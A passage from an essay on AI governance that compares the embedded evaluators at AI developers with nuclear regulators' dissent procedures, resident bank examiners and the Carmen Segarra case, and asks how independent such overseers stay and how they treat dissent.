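The NRC also has procedures for its own experts to disagree with it. An employee who objects to a draft decision can file a nonconcurrence, which requires a written response. If the response doesn't satisfy her, or the agency has already taken a position, she can file a differing professional opinion. A panel then examines the issue and reports to a senior manager. Contractors can file these opinions too, according to the NRC.

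Staff rarely use either route. In recent years, they have used the two about ten times a year or less in total, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which it had decided 24, and found that 15% of employees would be unwilling to file one. That is almost 600 people in a workforce of nearly 4,000, though the agency considered the finding encouraging.

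An internal dissent process can be too slow to affect the decision in dispute, as a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows. An emergency generator exploded during a test, leaving a reactor with one instead of two. Its licence allowed it to run that way for ten days. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62, and the NRC agreed over the objections of some of its own staff, who filed differing opinions. Dave Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, summarised the agency's answer to them as "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". Lochbaum was a long-standing critic of the NRC, so his summary is hardly neutral. The agency's target for deciding differing opinions was then 135 working days, about six months, so a dissenter could have won months after the 62 days were over.

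In March 2026, the NRC cut that target to between 11 and 21 working days, and cut the target for nonconcurrences from a historical 59 to between 11 and 15. Staff assigned to a dissent now work on nothing else until they finish it. In two trials, the agency took 7.5 working days on average, but two trials are too few to judge whether the faster reviews are as thorough. The agency will also rank each dissent by its importance for safety and spend more effort on the important ones. The two sides often disagree about how much a problem matters for safety, so a hasty ranking could settle the argument before anyone has examined it. Congress and the White House wanted these changes partly to speed up licensing.

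An AI developer could easily adopt this procedure, since it needs no new law and, on the NRC's figures, would take little time. It would also help an employee who objects to the company's safety policy itself, because the existing channels serve her badly. She could file a differing opinion and get a written answer from a panel that did not make the decision. To be useful, the answer would have to come before the release she objects to, and the panel would need access to every relevant compartment.

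### Examiners inside the banks

Anthropic compared METR's embedded staff to resident bank examiners because a big bank, like an AI developer, knows its own risks better than any outsider. Regulators therefore place examiners inside the bank to see those risks before they harm the public. Boero reports that Anthropic acknowledged the comparison is imperfect.

Bank examiners have much stronger legal rights than METR. American law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs, and a bank can show them privileged legal documents without losing the right to keep those documents from everyone else. No similar law would protect Anthropic if it shared such documents with METR. Senior examiners must also wait a year after leaving the government before working for a bank they recently supervised. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer, argued in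 Global Security Mag that the comparison with banking "works against" Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades.

But banking also shows how an overseer with full legal powers can become too deferential to use them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked the finance professor David Beim why it had not seen the crisis coming. He could question anyone, on condition that his report stayed secret. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, that managers watered down findings to reach a consensus, and that excessive secrecy gave power to gatekeepers who protected the banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.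 Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts, according to a 2014 ProPublica investigation.

Carmen Segarra was such an expert. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011, stationed her at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one, examiners discussed a deal in which Goldman would help a Spanish bank appear financially stronger than it might be. Michael Silva, who led the team, called the deal "legal but shady". Another examiner worried that pressing Goldman too hard would discourage it from disclosing such deals, although the law required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions. METR and Redwood Research admitted to a similar worry about OpenAI in 2026. They had more reason to worry, because OpenAI could stop inviting them.

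Segarra's own case concerned Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance. She and another examiner say that colleagues who examined other banks agreed. Silva pointed to a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct and pressed her for 40 minutes to change her conclusion. She refused, but offered to submit her findings and let her superiors overrule her. A week later, Silva dismissed her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's".

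The New York Fed says it dismissed Segarra for poor performance, not for her findings. Goldman says it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there. The recordings support some colleagues' complaints that she could be abrupt. She sued, but a judge dismissed the case without deciding who was right, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in 2015. The law she relied on protects reports of possible violations of laws or regulations, but the guidance at issue was only advisory.

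The recordings are good evidence of deference, because they captured what examiners said when they thought nobody outside would hear, but they don't establish why the New York Fed dismissed Segarra. Her manager advised her to sound less certain, which was nearly the opposite of what Beim had recommended. The New York Fed could have preserved both views by letting her submit her finding, recording its disagreement and overruling her. Even if she was a difficult colleague, her dismissal is a warning about how overseers treat their own dissenters. According to *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*, examiners on the New York Fed's team at JPMorgan reported similar trouble, saying they had been unable to do their job before the bank's huge trading losses of 2012.

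Secrecy helped hide the problem. Regulators keep examiners' findings confidential because news of a weakness could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. But this confidentiality also prevents outsiders from telling whether an examiner is tough or timid. Beim's criticisms became public only in 2011, when a commission investigating the crisis released his report among hundreds of other documents. ProPublica noted that after Segarra's recordings came out, senators called for hearings and Goldman reportedly tightened its rules on employees' trading.

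METR's right to publish its conclusions is an advantage over confidential bank supervision. AI developers have less need than banks to keep a bad assessment confidential, because they have no depositors who could cause them to collapse overnight by withdrawing their money. If METR became too friendly with Anthropic, other experts could at least read its reports and say so.

### What the working arrangements share

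| | Nuclear plants | Large banks | Intelligence agencies | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why the overseer gets in | The law requires it | The law requires it | The law requires it | Usually because the company agrees |
| Who chooses the overseer | The regulator | The regulator | The president or the agency's head | The company |
| What the overseer can see | Nearly everything an employee can | Nearly everything, including privileged documents | Classified records | At Anthropic, most internal systems, but not model architecture |
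| What can follow a bad finding | The regulator can order a shutdown | The regulator can impose fines and limits | Congress can investigate and cut funding | The evaluator can publish |
| What the public learns | Most inspection findings | Very little | Some reports, often redacted | The evaluator's report, with redactions |

In classified work, nuclear regulation and banking, overseers can see secrets but are not free to spread them. This is good evidence that controlled access can work in principle, even where a leak could get people killed. It is weaker evidence that it would work at a small nonprofit, which can only dismiss or sue staff who leak, whereas an official who reveals classified information can go to prison.

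AI developers mostly lack the first two features in the table, an overseer with legal authority to enter and one they didn't choose. The European Union is a partial exception. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information about the most capable general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, but it isn't known to have stationed anyone inside a developer. In the United States, an embedded evaluator who finds that a company has moved the relevant files can complain publicly but, unlike a resident inspector, has no legal authority to invoke.

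Independent review of the overseers is the weakest feature even in the older fields. GAO audits intelligence inspectors general and an inspector general audits the NRC, and both have found serious faults. The New York Fed commissioned a frank review of itself, hired experts afterwards, and then dismissed one of them. An AI developer, its evaluator and any future regulator will probably all need an outsider to check periodically whether they still disagree with one another often enough.
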